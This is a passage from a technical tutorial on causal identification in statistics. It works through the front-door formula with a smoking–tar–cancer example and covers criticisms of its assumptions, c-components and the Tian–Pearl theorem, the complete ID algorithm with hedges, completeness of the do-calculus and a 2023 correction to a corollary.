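| Smokers (X=1) | 315 of 450 get cancer (0.7) | 25 of 50 (0.5) | 340 of 500 (0.68) |
| Non-smokers (X=0) | 15 of 50 (0.3) | 45 of 450 (0.1) | 60 of 500 (0.12) |

The raw contrast is 0.68 against 0.12, which would make smoking responsible for 56 points of cancer risk.

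For the front-door formula, we first need the effect of tar. Half the people smoke, so

P(Y=1 | do(Z=1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

P(Y=1 | do(Z=0)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30

A direct comparison of people with and without tar would have given 0.66 against 0.14, because nine in ten people with tar are smokers. Smoking gives 90 per cent of people tar and not smoking gives 10 per cent, so

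P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.48

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.32

Smoking raises the risk of cancer by 16 percentage points, well under a third of the raw difference. In this example, the effect equals the increase in the chance of tar due to smoking (0.8) multiplied by the increase in the chance of cancer due to tar (0.2).

We can check the answer by making up a genotype that fits the records. Suppose half the people carry it, and 90 per cent of carriers smoke but only 10 per cent of the others do. Without tar, 55 per cent of carriers and 5 per cent of the others get cancer, and tar adds 20 percentage points in both groups. These figures reproduce every cell of the table. If everyone smoked, 90 per cent would have tar, so the cancer rate would be 0.55 + 0.18 = 0.73 among carriers and 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23 among the others. The average is 0.48, the same as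 the front-door formula gave without any data on the genotype.

The formula needs smokers without tar and non-smokers with it. If tar occurred in all smokers and in nobody else, we could not tell from the records whether tar or the genotype was causing cancer. This makes the example awkward, because something other than smoking must put tar in people's lungs without being related to smoking or affecting cancer except through tar.

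### Are the assumptions ever credible?

In the discussion of Pearl's 1995 paper, David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that situations in which anyone could make the front-door assumptions with confidence seemed "likely to be exceptional". Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin objected to the tar example because smokers might be more likely to live in cities, where polluted air also deposits tar, or to spend time with other smokers and breathe in their smoke. Pearl replied that the graph explicitly shows the assumption of no such confounding, as a missing bidirected edge between smoking and tar, and that drawing a graph prompts the modeller to ask, for every pair of variables, whether an edge is missing. His reply answers the charge that graphs hide assumptions, but it doesn't make the assumption about tar more likely to be true.

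Rosenbaum offered a real case in which the formula would mislead. A large heart-disease trial randomly assigned patients to the drug clofibrate or a placebo. In the clofibrate group, 15 per cent of those who took the drug reliably died within five years, compared with 25 per cent of those who did not. Applied to the graph assignment → amount taken → survival, the front-door criterion would suggest that the drug saves lives. But in the placebo group the figures were 15 and 28 per cent, and total mortality was similar in the two arms. People who take their pills evidently differ from people who don't. Pearl answered that the graph was wrong, since hidden causes link the amount taken to survival, and that the data are inconsistent with it. He is right about both, but the placebo group revealed the mistake, and researchers with observational records rarely have anything like it.

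Imbens still held this view in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019). He complained that even people who like the tar example don't defend its assumptions, and he found the best-known application, a study of job training by Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin, hard to accept as a credible case. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the criterion as virtually absent from the social sciences, but adds that its assumptions are more plausible if they only have to hold among people with the same measured characteristics.

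The most careful attempt to find a convincing case is *The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024), which studied tipping on 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Passengers could get a lower fare by authorising the company to match them with another rider. They tipped on 20.4 per cent of ordinary rides and 8.7 per cent of rides with sharing authorised. Drivers blamed sharing, but thrifty people are both more likely to accept a cheaper ride and less likely to tip, and the data did not include a measure of thrift.

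The mediator is whether the passenger actually shared the ride, which happened on 70 per cent of the authorised rides. An algorithm decides this based on who else is travelling in the same direction at the time. Bellemare and colleagues compared rides between the same two districts, in the same two-hour slot and with the same fare, and argued that whether a passenger is matched is then as good as random. Using linear regression, they estimated that authorising sharing raised the chance of sharing by 67.7 percentage points and that sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 points. Multiplying the two gives an effect of −0.78 points. A regression with the same controls but without the front-door step gave −6.28 points, so most of the gap in tipping seems to come from who chooses shared rides.

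The random element is much easier to believe in here than in the tar example, because the matching algorithm has no information about how thrifty a passenger is. The fare is a weaker point, because authorising a shared ride changes the fare and people tip according to the fare, so authorising can affect the tip even without sharing. Bellemare and colleagues answer that passengers see both fares before they choose, which makes the fare a cause of the choice. But the fare a passenger pays still depends on which option they pick, so it seems safer to read the estimate as the effect of authorising at a given fare. Positivity also fails in one direction, because nobody who refused to share ended up sharing. The estimate therefore applies only to people who authorised sharing.

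Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, list a few medical applications, including one on special ambulances for stroke patients, where nobody recorded how the crews decided whether to wait for one. The variable in the middle is the time until the patient gets a clot-dissolving drug. This seems a reasonable choice if speed is the ambulance's main benefit, though any other benefit would break the first condition. The formula may still be useful in that case, because Breum and colleagues describe work showing that, under different assumptions, it gives the part of the effect that passes through the middle variable even when the treatment also acts directly.

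### Looking for a derivation

The back-door and front-door criteria come with formulas already derived from the three rules, so a researcher can use them without applying the rules directly. Each criterion only tests a proposed set of variables. *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets* (2022) gives algorithms that find all the sets in a graph that satisfy the front-door criterion. The front-door formula also holds in some graphs that fail this criterion, and Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, give weaker conditions that cover more of these graphs.

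For other graphs, researchers have to find their own derivation, and the rules give no guidance on which to apply next. At each step several may be available, in either direction and with many choices of Z and W, and a sequence can go round in circles. Galles and Pearl tried to make the search systematic for the effect of a single variable X. They gave four conditions, and showed that the rules yield a formula if any of them holds:

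- no directed path leads from X to Y;
- no open back-door path connects X and Y;
- some set B blocks all the back-door paths, and the effect of X on B is itself identifiable;
- two sets of variables exist that together satisfy a more general version of the front-door criterion.

A computer can check these conditions in a time that grows only as a power of the number of variables. Galles and Pearl also argued that if all four fail, no sequence of rules can remove the do(). This is not correct, as a graph with four measured variables shows:

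A → B → X → Y, with A ↔ X and A ↔ Y

The arrow from X to Y is direct, so the first condition fails, and no variable lies between them to play the part of tar. The back-door path X ← B ← A ↔ Y is open unless we condition on A or B. But A is a collider on the path X ↔ A ↔ Y and B is its descendant, so conditioning on either one opens that path. All four conditions therefore fail. Yet there is a derivation:

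1. P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(b)), by Rule 3, because B affects Y only through X.
2. P(y | do(x), do(b)) = P(y | x, do(b)), by Rule 2. Setting B removes the arrow from A to B, so the only back-door path left is X ↔ A ↔ Y, which is blocked at A.
3. P(y | x, do(b)) = P(x, y | do(b)) / P(x | do(b)), by the definition of conditional probability.
4. Adjusting for A gives both parts of the fraction, because A blocks every back-door path from B.

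The result is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_a P(x, y | a, b) P(a) / Σ_a P(x | a, b) P(a)

The four-line derivation starts by inserting an action on B, a variable that does not appear in the question. The rules contain no guidance for choosing this step, and two experts in the calculus had mistakenly concluded that no derivation was possible.

A failed search therefore did not prove that the effect was unidentifiable. The derivation might have needed a step that nobody had thought of, or there might have been no derivation even though another method would give a formula. Pearl had left open whether his three rules were enough for every identifiable effect, and nobody settled that until 2006. To show that an effect was not identifiable, researchers had to construct a pair of rival models, like the xor model and the constant model, or find a pattern in the graph for which someone had already constructed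 such a pair.

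## Hidden common causes and the Tian–Pearl theorem

Proving that an effect is identifiable with the do-calculus requires finding a derivation. In 2002 Tian and Pearl gave a test that needs no such search for the effect of a single variable X on all the other measured variables jointly. This effect is identifiable if and only if no path made entirely of bidirected edges joins X to one of its children. Hidden common causes that do not create such a path do not prevent identification, however many there are.

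### The observational distribution as a mixture

If we could see the hidden variables, the joint distribution would factorise in the usual way, with one factor for each variable given its parents. Because we can't see them, the distribution of the measured variables is an average over their values:

P(v) = Σ_u P(u) ∏ P(v_i | pa_i, u_i)

Here pa_i stands for the measured parents of V_i and u_i for its hidden ones. The sum runs over all combinations of values of the hidden variables, so P(v) is a mixture of products. Setting X removes the factor P(x | pa_x, u_x) from every product in the sum and leaves the other factors unchanged.

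In a fully observed network, we could remove that factor by dividing. With hidden variables, the factor can differ between terms of the sum, and we know only the total. In the hospital example, we predicted the trial by dividing the share of all patients who were severely ill, took the drug and recovered (0.20) by 0.8, and the corresponding share for mildly ill patients (0.09) by 0.2. Without the severity column, we would know only the sum, 0.29.

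### C-components and c-factors

Hidden variables usually tie together only some of the factors. In the smoking graph, the genotype U influences smoking (X) and cancer (Y) but not tar (Z), so the factor for tar comes out of the sum:

P(x, z, y) = P(z | x) × Σ_u P(u) P(x | u) P(y | z, u)

Tian and Pearl generalised this with c-components, short for "confounded components". Two measured variables belong to the same c-component if a path of bidirected edges joins them. A variable without bidirected edges is a c-component by itself. The smoking graph has two c-components, {X, Y} and {Z}. Richardson (2022) uses the other common name, districts, in *The ID Algorithm Reformulated via Fixing*.

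Bidirected edges join all the measured variables that a given hidden variable influences, so these variables lie in the same c-component. No hidden variable appears in the factors of two different c-components. The big sum therefore splits into separate sums, one for each c-component:

P(v) = Q_1 × Q_2 × … × Q_k

Each Q_j, called a c-factor, is the product of the factors of the variables in its c-component, averaged over the hidden variables that influence them. By the truncated factorisation, it equals the distribution of those variables under an intervention that sets all the other measured variables. In the smoking graph, the c-factor of {X, Y} is P(x, y | do(z)), the joint distribution of smoking and cancer in an experiment that fixes everyone's tar level.

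### Why every c-factor is identifiable

We can't compute P(u), P(x | u) or P(y | z, u) from the records, but we can always compute the c-factor that they make up. Tian and Pearl's lemma gives the formula. Number the variables so that causes come before effects. Then

Q_j = ∏ P(v_i | v_1, …, v_{i−1}), with one factor for each V_i in the c-component

We write P(v) as a product in which each variable is conditioned on all the variables before it, and assign each factor to the c-component of its variable. For the smoking graph, the product is P(x) P(z | x) P(y | x, z). We assign P(z | x) to {Z}, and P(x) P(y | x, z) to {X, Y}.

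With the figures from the smoking table, the share of people who would both smoke and get cancer if everyone had tar is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Conditioning on tar instead gives 0.63, since 315 of the 500 people with tar in the records are smokers with cancer. The conditional figure is higher because smokers are nine tenths of the people with tar but only half of the population.

The proof adds one variable at a time. With a single variable, the only c-factor is P(v_1), so the lemma holds. Suppose it holds for every graph with n variables, and take a graph with n + 1. Let L be the last variable in the order, and let Q′ be the c-factor of the c-component that contains L.

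1. P(v) equals Q′ multiplied by the other c-factors.
2. L has no children, because it comes last. It therefore appears only in Q′, and summing P(v) over L leaves the other c-factors unchanged.
3. The sum is the distribution of the first n variables. Removing L from the graph may break up its own c-component, but the others stay as they were. By assumption, each of their c-factors is the product that the lemma gives.
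4. P(v) is the product of all n + 1 conditional probabilities. Dividing it by the other c-factors cancels every conditional probability except those of the variables in L's c-component, and the result is Q′.

The same induction shows which variables P(v_i | v_1, …, v_{i−1}) depends on. In the graph restricted to the first i variables, they are the members of the c-component containing V_i and their parents. If the graph has no bidirected edges, these are just V_i and its parents, and the lemma reduces to the ordinary Markov factorisation.

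### The theorem

Let Q_X be the c-factor of the c-component that contains X. The theorem states that the effect of X on all the other variables is identifiable if and only if no bidirected path joins X to any of its children, and that it is then

P(v | do(x)) = (P(v) / Q_X) × Σ_x′ Q_X

In P(v) / Q_X, X has the value that we set. In the sum, x′ runs over all the values of X.

The factor P(x | pa_x, u_x) appears only in Q_X, so setting X removes it from Q_X and leaves the other c-factors unchanged. The lemma gives those other c-factors, and their product is P(v) / Q_X. We still need Q_X without X's factor. The value of X can appear only in X's own factor and in the factors of its children. If no bidirected path joins X to a child, none of the children's factors are in Q_X. Summing Q_X over X then turns X's own factor into 1 and changes nothing else, so the sum is Q_X without X's factor. Multiplying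 it by P(v) / Q_X gives the formula.

In the smoking graph, the only child of smoking is tar, which is in a different c-component. The formula gives

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z | x) × Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | x′, z)

Summing over z gives the front-door formula and the figure of 0.48 for smokers. Deriving the front-door formula with the three rules took seven lines. If no bidirected edge touches X, Q_X is P(x | pa_x) and its sum over X is 1. The Tian–Pearl formula then reduces to dividing P(v) by P(x | pa_x), which gave 0.70 for the hospital.

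To prove the converse, we need two models with the same observational distribution but different effects of X whenever a bidirected path joins X to one of its children. If the path is a single edge, the xor model and the constant model are such a pair. Tian and Pearl sketch the general case and leave the full proof to a technical report, but an example with coin tosses can show how it works. In the graph X → Y with X ↔ M ↔ Y, let U1 and U2 be fair coins that represent the hidden variables behind the two bidirected edges.

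| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| X | U1 | U1 |
| M | U1 xor U2 | U2 |
| Y | U2 xor X | U2 |

In the records of both models, X and M are independent fair coins and Y always equals M. If someone sets X to 1, Y still always equals M in the second model. In the first, Y is U2 xor 1 and M is U1 xor U2, so they agree only when U1 is 1, which happens half the time. The two models therefore differ in P(m, y | do(x)). As before, flipping Y one time in ten in both models makes every combination of values possible.

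A longer bidirected path works in the same way, with one coin for each bidirected edge. In the first model, each variable between X and the child is the xor of its two coins, and the child is the xor of its coin and X. The second model is the same, except that the variable next to X does not depend on the coin it shares with X, and the child does not depend on X. In the observational data from both models, the number of 1s among the variables after X on the path is always even. After someone sets X, this number is still always even in the second model but is even only half the time in the first.

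### An example with hidden causes everywhere

The theorem and formula are most useful in graphs where every variable shares a hidden common cause with some other variable. The second example in Tian and Pearl's paper has the arrows X → Z1, Z1 → Z2, X → Y, Z1 → Y and Z2 → Y, and the bidirected edges X ↔ Z2 and Z1 ↔ Y. It can be read as the smoking graph with one more variable, where X is smoking, Z1 is tar, Z2 is cancer and Y is death within ten years. Smoking, tar and cancer may each affect death directly. The genotype is still a hidden common cause of smoking and cancer, and tar and death now have one too. This might be dirty air, which leaves tar in the lungs and also strains the heart.

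The back-door criterion does not apply to the effect of smoking on death. The path X ↔ Z2 → Y is open, and the variables that could block it are descendants of smoking. The front-door criterion does not apply either, because smoking has a direct arrow to death.

The c-components are {X, Z2} and {Z1, Y}. The children of X are Z1 and Y, and neither is in the c-component of X, so the effect is identifiable. The order X, Z1, Z2, Y gives

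P(v) = P(x) P(z1 | x) P(z2 | x, z1) P(y | x, z1, z2)

By the lemma, the two c-factors are

Q_X = P(x) P(z2 | x, z1)

Q_2 = P(z1 | x) P(y | x, z1, z2)

The theorem tells us to keep Q_2 and sum Q_X over X:

P(z1, z2, y | do(x)) = P(z1 | x) P(y | x, z1, z2) × Σ_x′ P(x′) P(z2 | x′, z1)

The earlier smoking figures include everything we need except the death rates. Suppose that in the records 10 per cent of non-smokers without tar or cancer die within ten years, that smoking and tar each add 10 percentage points, and that cancer adds 40. If everyone smoked, 90 per cent would have tar and 48 per cent would get cancer, so the death rate would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.482. If nobody smoked, 10 per cent would have tar and 32 per cent would get cancer, so the death rate would be 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.238. Smoking therefore raises the death rate by about 24 points. In the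 records, the death rate is 0.562 among smokers and 0.158 among non-smokers, a difference of about 40 points.

Dirty air may account for part of the 10 points for tar, and we can't tell how much from the records. The formula for smoking is still correct, but the effect of tar on death is not identifiable in this graph, because tar has both an arrow and a bidirected edge to death.

Another of Tian and Pearl's examples is a chain, X1 → X2 → X3 → X4 → Y, with the bidirected edges X1 ↔ X3, X2 ↔ X4 and X3 ↔ Y. Its c-components are {X1, X3, Y} and {X2, X4}. Any two neighbours in the chain belong to different c-components, so for each of the first four variables, the effect on all the others is identifiable. For X1, the formula is

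P(x2, x3, x4, y | do(x1)) = P(x2 | x1) P(x4 | x1, x2, x3) × Σ_x1′ P(x1′) P(x3 | x1′, x2) P(y | x1′, x2, x3, x4)

Adding one bidirected edge between two neighbours, such as X1 ↔ X2, would put all five variables in one c-component. None of the four effects on all the other variables would then be identifiable.

### Effects on some of the other variables

Researchers usually want to know the effect on one outcome, not on every variable in the graph. The effect on a set of outcomes S may be identifiable even if the joint effect on all variables isn't. To test for this, Tian and Pearl delete every variable that is neither in S nor an ancestor of S. The effect of X on S is identifiable if no bidirected path joins X to any of its children in the remaining graph.

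We can delete these variables because they influence nothing in S. If we sum the mixture over them, starting with the last in the order, each of their factors in turn sums to 1. The remaining mixture factorises according to the smaller graph. We can then apply the theorem to that graph and sum over any remaining variables outside S.

The M-shaped graph of a drug (X), a visit to the doctor (M) and hospital admission (Y) shows the difference. If nobody recorded anxiety or frailty and the drug may affect admission, the graph is X → Y with X ↔ M ↔ Y. The coin models above have this graph, so the joint effect on M and Y is not identifiable. But M is not an ancestor of Y, so we can delete it when computing the effect on Y alone. No bidirected edge then remains, and P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). Comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't therefore gives the correct effect, as we found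 earlier for a drug that does nothing.

The answer changes if a researcher asks about the drug's effect among people who had seen a doctor. *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects* (Tian, 2012), a conference paper from 2004, extends the test to effects within a subgroup. The test now keeps the variables that define the subgroup and their ancestors, along with the outcomes and their ancestors. M therefore stays in the graph, as does the bidirected path from X to Y, and the test no longer guarantees a formula. The coin models show that no formula exists, because after someone sets X to 1, people with M=1 always have Y=1 in the second model, but only half of them do in the first.

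### How it relates to the earlier criteria

Tian and Pearl prove that, for a single treatment X and a single outcome Y, their test succeeds whenever the back-door criterion, the front-door criterion or the four conditions of Galles and Pearl do. Their proof shows that if the test fails, there is a bidirected path from X to one of its children on which every variable is an ancestor of Y, and that none of the older criteria can apply when such a path exists.

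For the back-door criterion, we follow that bidirected path from X, looking for an open path to Y. Every variable between X and the child is a collider on the path. If the adjustment set contains a collider or one of its descendants, the path is open at that point and we continue to the next variable. If it contains neither, we leave the bidirected path there and follow the arrows from the collider to Y, since nothing in the adjustment set lies on them. If we never have to leave, we reach the child and follow the arrows from there to Y. Every variable on this last stretch is a descendant of X, which a back-door set can't contain, so the set can't block it. In each case an open back-door path remains. Tian and Pearl's appendix also covers the case in which the arrows from a collider to Y pass through X.

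In the smoking graph, suppose that dirty air were more common where smokers live, so that smoking (X) and tar (Z) had a hidden common cause. The edge X ↔ Z would then be an open back-door path from smoking to tar, which the front-door criterion forbids. It would also be a bidirected path from X to its child Z.

Unlike these criteria, Tian and Pearl's test does not require researchers to propose a set of variables to adjust for or a set of mediators. They check whether a path of bidirected edges connects X to any of its children.

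### What to measure

Tian and Pearl conclude from the theorem that the confounding that matters is between the treatment X and its immediate children on the pathways to the outcome, whereas the usual advice is to look for anything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. They suggest that researchers look for intermediate variables that are free of such confounding.

When the hospital doesn't record severity, the drug's only child is recovery, and severity affects both. Suppose that the drug works only through its concentration in the blood, which the hospital measures. Concentration is now the drug's only child, and the effect is identifiable if concentration shares no hidden common cause with either the doctors' choice or recovery. A hidden common cause of concentration and recovery would complete a bidirected path from the drug to concentration, because severity already joins the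 doctors' choice to recovery. Either condition could easily fail. Severely ill patients may clear the drug more slowly, and weak kidneys might both raise the concentration and slow recovery.

In *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026), Väänänen, Cui and colleagues turn this into a systematic method. They start from a graph in which an effect is not identifiable and consider one further measurement. It can be a mediator that carries the whole influence of an existing arrow, or the common causes behind one bidirected edge. For a single treatment, they look only at ancestors of the outcome and prove two simple results:

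- If only one child of X has a bidirected path to X, measuring a mediator between X and that child makes the effect identifiable.
- If one bidirected edge lies on every bidirected path from X to its children, measuring the common causes behind that edge makes the effect identifiable.

The first result follows from the theorem because the mediator replaces the old child as a child of X, and no bidirected edge touches the mediator. If two children of X lie on directed paths to the outcome and each has its own bidirected edge to X, measuring a single mediator is not enough.

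Väänänen and Cui's team also checked all of the more than 469 million cases with two to six variables in which every variable is an ancestor of the outcome and the effect is not identifiable. One measurement was enough in 92 per cent of cases with three variables, 68 per cent with five and 55 per cent with six. These figures are probably too optimistic for real studies, because they give every possible graph equal weight and rest on the assumption that the new variable shares no hidden common causes with the others, which might be false for blood concentration.

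Even with the right measurements, researchers still have to estimate the formula from a finite sample. *Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* (2020) calls a treatment that passes the test "primal fixable" and gives several estimators for its effect. If the variables are continuous, the formula can require estimating probability densities and integrating over them. Guo and Nabi (2024), in *Average Causal Effect Estimation in DAGs with Hidden Variables*, replace these steps with a series of regressions and density ratios, which they implement in the R package flexCausal. The package can handle every graph in which the treatment passes the test, because the same formula applies to all of them.

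### Effects that the test misses

The condition is necessary and sufficient for computing the joint effect of X on all the other variables, but only sufficient for computing its effect on a chosen set of outcomes. The graph on which Galles and Pearl's conditions failed, now called the napkin graph, also shows that the condition isn't necessary in the second case. It has the arrows A → B → X → Y and the bidirected edges A ↔ X and A ↔ Y. Every variable is an ancestor of Y, so we can't delete any, and the bidirected path X ↔ A ↔ Y joins X to its child. The test therefore fails, although the three rules gave a formula for P(y | do(x)).

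C-factors lead to the same formula. The c-components are {B} and {A, X, Y}, and the lemma gives the second c-factor:

P(a, x, y | do(b)) = P(a) P(x | a, b) P(y | a, b, x)

This is the distribution of A, X and Y when someone sets B. Setting B removes the arrow from A to B, which was A's only arrow, so A is no longer an ancestor of Y. We can therefore sum over A, which leaves P(x, y | do(b)). The graph for this distribution is X → Y without bidirected edges, so conditioning on X gives its effect on Y:

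P(y | do(x)) = P(x, y | do(b)) / P(x | do(b))

The value of b makes no difference, because B affects Y only through X.

The test failed on the original graph because A was still an ancestor of Y. Removing one c-component first, and only then deleting the variables that no longer lead to the outcome, solved this problem. In larger graphs, deleting variables can break the remaining c-component into smaller ones, and the same two steps can then be repeated on each one. In 2004 Tian still described it as an open problem whether an effect is unidentifiable when these steps can go no further.

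## The complete identification algorithm

Tian's procedure isolates a c-component and then deletes the variables that no longer lead to the outcome. It cannot continue if the remaining variables all belong to one c-component and all still lead to the outcome. Two teams proved in 2006 that no formula can compute the effect from observational data in that case.

Shpitser and Pearl condensed the version of the algorithm in Tian's 2002 doctoral dissertation into seven lines, called the ID algorithm. Huang and Valtorta, working independently, stayed closer to Tian and Pearl's version. In *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2006), they proved that version complete for every causal graph, including graphs in which one hidden variable influences three or more measured ones.

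### The seven lines

The ID algorithm starts from a set of treatments, a set of outcomes, the observational distribution and the causal graph. It works by calling itself on smaller problems, and each call carries out the first line that applies:

1. If there are no treatments, sum the distribution over everything except the outcomes and return the result.
2. If some variables are not ancestors of the outcomes, sum over them, delete them and start again.
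3. If some variables influence the outcomes only through the treatments, add them to the treatments and start again. Setting them changes nothing once the treatments are set, and it removes the arrows into them.
4. Take the treatments out of the graph. If the rest has several c-components, find the c-factor of each one (its distribution when all other variables are set) in a separate call. Multiply the c-factors and sum over the variables that are not outcomes.
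5. Otherwise the rest is a single c-component S. If the whole graph, including the treatments, is also a single c-component, report failure.
6. If S is a c-component of the whole graph, compute its c-factor with Tian and Pearl's lemma, sum over the variables in S that are not outcomes and return the result.
7. Otherwise S lies inside a larger c-component. Compute the c-factor of that c-component with the lemma, drop the variables outside it and start again with the c-factor in place of the original distribution.

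Lines 7 and 2 are Tian's two steps.

In the smoking graph (X → Z → Y with X ↔ Y), line 4 applies first, because tar and cancer are in different c-components once we take out smoking. This gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | do(x, y)) × P(y | do(x, z))

For the tar factor, line 2 deletes cancer and line 6 returns P(z | x). For the cancer factor, line 7 restricts the graph to {X, Y}, whose c-factor is P(x) P(y | x, z). Smoking affects cancer only through tar, which this graph omits, so line 2 sums over smoking. Line 1 then returns Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | x′, z). Multiplying the two factors and summing over z gives the front-door formula.

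### One more arrow

An example adapted from Shpitser and Pearl's 2006 paper concerns contraception. A woman's dating habits (W1) influence whether she uses contraception (X), which influences whether she becomes pregnant (Y1). Her alcohol use (W2) influences whether she has an accident (Y2). The graph is

W1 → X → Y1 and W2 → Y2, with W1 ↔ Y1, W1 ↔ W2, W2 ↔ X and W2 ↔ Y2

We want the joint effect of contraception on pregnancy and accidents. Tian and Pearl's test fails because the bidirected path X ↔ W2 ↔ W1 ↔ Y1 joins X to its child.

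The ID algorithm succeeds. Dating habits influence the outcomes only through contraception, so line 3 adds W1 to the treatments. Line 4 then finds two c-components, {Y1} and {W2, Y2}. None of the other variables influences alcohol use or accidents, so lines 2 and 1 return P(w2, y2) for {W2, Y2}. For pregnancy, line 2 deletes W2 and Y2, line 7 isolates {W1, Y1}, and lines 2 and 1 sum over W1. The result is

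P(y1, y2 | do(x)) = Σ_w2 P(w2, y2) × Σ_w1 P(w1) P(y1 | x, w1)

This is the recorded accident rate multiplied by the pregnancy rate adjusted for dating habits.

Now suppose dating habits also influence alcohol use, which adds the arrow W1 → W2. Line 3 no longer applies, because dating habits can now lead to accidents without going through contraception. The four variables other than X form one c-component, and so does the whole graph, so line 5 returns failure.

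We can still compute the effect on each outcome separately. Contraception doesn't influence accidents, so P(y2 | do(x)) is P(y2), and adjusting for dating habits still gives the effect on pregnancy. But the records no longer determine how often pregnancy and accidents would occur together.

### Hedges

Whenever line 5 fails, the graph contains a structure called a hedge. Its building block is a C-forest, a set of variables that bidirected edges link together, with some of its members designated as roots. Every other member must lead to a root along arrows inside the set. A **hedge** for P(y | do(x)) consists of two C-forests with the same roots, one inside the other, such that

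- the larger C-forest contains at least one treatment and the smaller one contains none, and
- every root is an outcome or leads to an outcome along arrows that avoid all the treatments.

In the graph X → Y with X ↔ Y, the C-forests are {X, Y} and {Y}, both with root Y. In the contraception graph with the extra arrow, the larger C-forest contains all five variables and the smaller one contains all but X. The roots of both are pregnancy and accidents.

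To prove that a hedge blocks identification, Shpitser and Pearl build two models out of coin tosses. For the contraception graph, the fair coins U1, U2, U3 and U4 represent the hidden causes behind W1 ↔ Y1, W1 ↔ W2, W2 ↔ X and W2 ↔ Y2, respectively.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | U1 xor U2 | U1 xor U2 |
| X | U3 | U3 |
| W2 | W1 xor U2 xor U3 xor U4 | W1 xor U2 xor U4 |
| Y2 | W2 xor U4 | W2 xor U4 |
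| Y1 | X xor U1 | U1 |

In the first model, each coin reaches the two roots twice in total and cancels out. For example, U3 reaches pregnancy through X and accidents through W2. Pregnancy and accidents therefore always coincide in the records. In the second model, the variables in the smaller C-forest do not depend on X or on the coin that X shares with W2. Pregnancy and accidents again always coincide, and the two models have the same observational distribution.

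Setting X breaks its link to U3. In the first model, U3 then affects only accidents, so pregnancy and accidents coincide only half the time. In the second model, they still always coincide. As before, flipping Y2 one time in ten in both models makes every combination of values possible.

This proves that the smaller problem on which line 5 fails has no solution. The original effect might still be identifiable if the sum in line 4 removed the difference between the rival models. Huang and Valtorta rule this out by altering the models so that each variable in the sum passes a noisy signal of its value to one of its descendants. The summation does not remove this signal, so the altered models still give different values for the original effect.

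### The do-calculus is complete

Pearl's three rules are complete, meaning that the rules and ordinary probability calculations are enough to derive a formula without do() for every identifiable effect. The proof shows that each step of the algorithm, which finds a formula for every identifiable effect, is an application of the rules.

Line 3 applies Rule 3 in reverse to insert an action that has no effect. In the napkin graph (A → B → X → Y with A ↔ X and A ↔ Y), line 3 inserts do(a) and do(b). Galles and Pearl had overlooked the step of inserting do(b).

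Huang and Valtorta derive the steps of their algorithm from Rules 2 and 3 alone, and show that Rule 1 is redundant. To delete an observation, we can turn it into an action with Rule 2 and then delete the action with Rule 3. Whenever the condition for Rule 1 holds, so do the conditions for the other two, because they apply to the same graph with more arrows deleted, and deleting arrows can't open a path.

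The completeness proof therefore gives a procedure for deriving any identifiable effect, though Huang and Valtorta admit that causal modellers may not find its steps easy to understand. If the algorithm fails, no other method can compute the effect from P(V) and the graph alone.

### Effects within a subgroup

Doctors often want to know the effect of a treatment on patients with a particular test result, P(y | do(x), w). The 2006 conference paper *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives an algorithm for such effects. The algorithm uses Rule 2 to turn as many of the observations W as possible into actions, runs the ID algorithm on the joint distribution of the outcomes and the remaining observations, and divides by the distribution of those observations. Shpitser and Pearl proved that it succeeds for every identifiable conditional effect,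 so the algorithm and the do-calculus are both complete for conditional effects. They also showed that the general algorithm in Tian's 2004 paper can return a formula for a conditional effect that is not identifiable.

Conditioning can make an effect identifiable. Suppose dirty air is a hidden common cause of smoking and tar, and only tar influences cancer, so the graph is X → Z → Y with X ↔ Z. We can't compute the effect of smoking on cancer, because we can't compute its effect on tar. But if someone made everybody smoke, the cancer rate among people with tar would be the same as in the records. In other graphs, conditioning makes an identifiable effect unidentifiable, as it did in the M-shaped graph when we restricted the study to people who had seen a doctor.

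Conditional effects also help evaluate treatment plans in which the doctor chooses each treatment after seeing test results. The plan determines the treatment for each possible set of results, so its effect is an average of conditional effects.

### The 2023 correction

In Corollary 3 of their 2006 paper, Shpitser and Pearl also turned their result into a test on the graph, by which an effect is identifiable exactly when there is no hedge for the effect of any subset of the treatments on any subset of the outcomes. They repeated the test in their 2008 paper. In *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (2023), Shpitser reports that the corollary is wrong as stated and credits Ema Perkovic with bringing a counterexample to his attention. The error does not affect the algorithm or the proof of its completeness.

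The counterexample amounts to the napkin graph with one more arrow, B → Y:

A → B → X → Y and B → Y, with A ↔ X and A ↔ Y

The effect of X alone on Y is not identifiable. The sets {A, X, Y} and {A, Y} form a hedge with roots A and Y, because A leads to Y through B. Corollary 3 therefore implies that the joint effect of B and X is not identifiable either. But setting B cuts A off from Y, and the algorithm returns

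P(y | do(b, x)) = Σ_a P(x, y | a, b) P(a) / Σ_a P(x | a, b) P(a)

This is the same formula as for the original napkin graph.

The corollary was right about subsets of the outcomes. If we could compute the joint effect on pregnancy and accidents, summing over accidents would give the effect on pregnancy. The mistake was to treat subsets of the treatments the same way, because setting an additional variable can remove the influence that made the smaller problem unsolvable. In the corrected version, an effect is unidentifiable exactly when there is a hedge for that effect with all its treatments.

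Väänänen and colleagues, who use the corrected version, add that a failed run returns two graphs from which a hedge can be built, rather than the hedge itself. Their definition allows each variable in a C-forest at most one child, so to build the hedge in the contraception example we would have to delete the arrow W1 → X.

### Fixing variables one at a time

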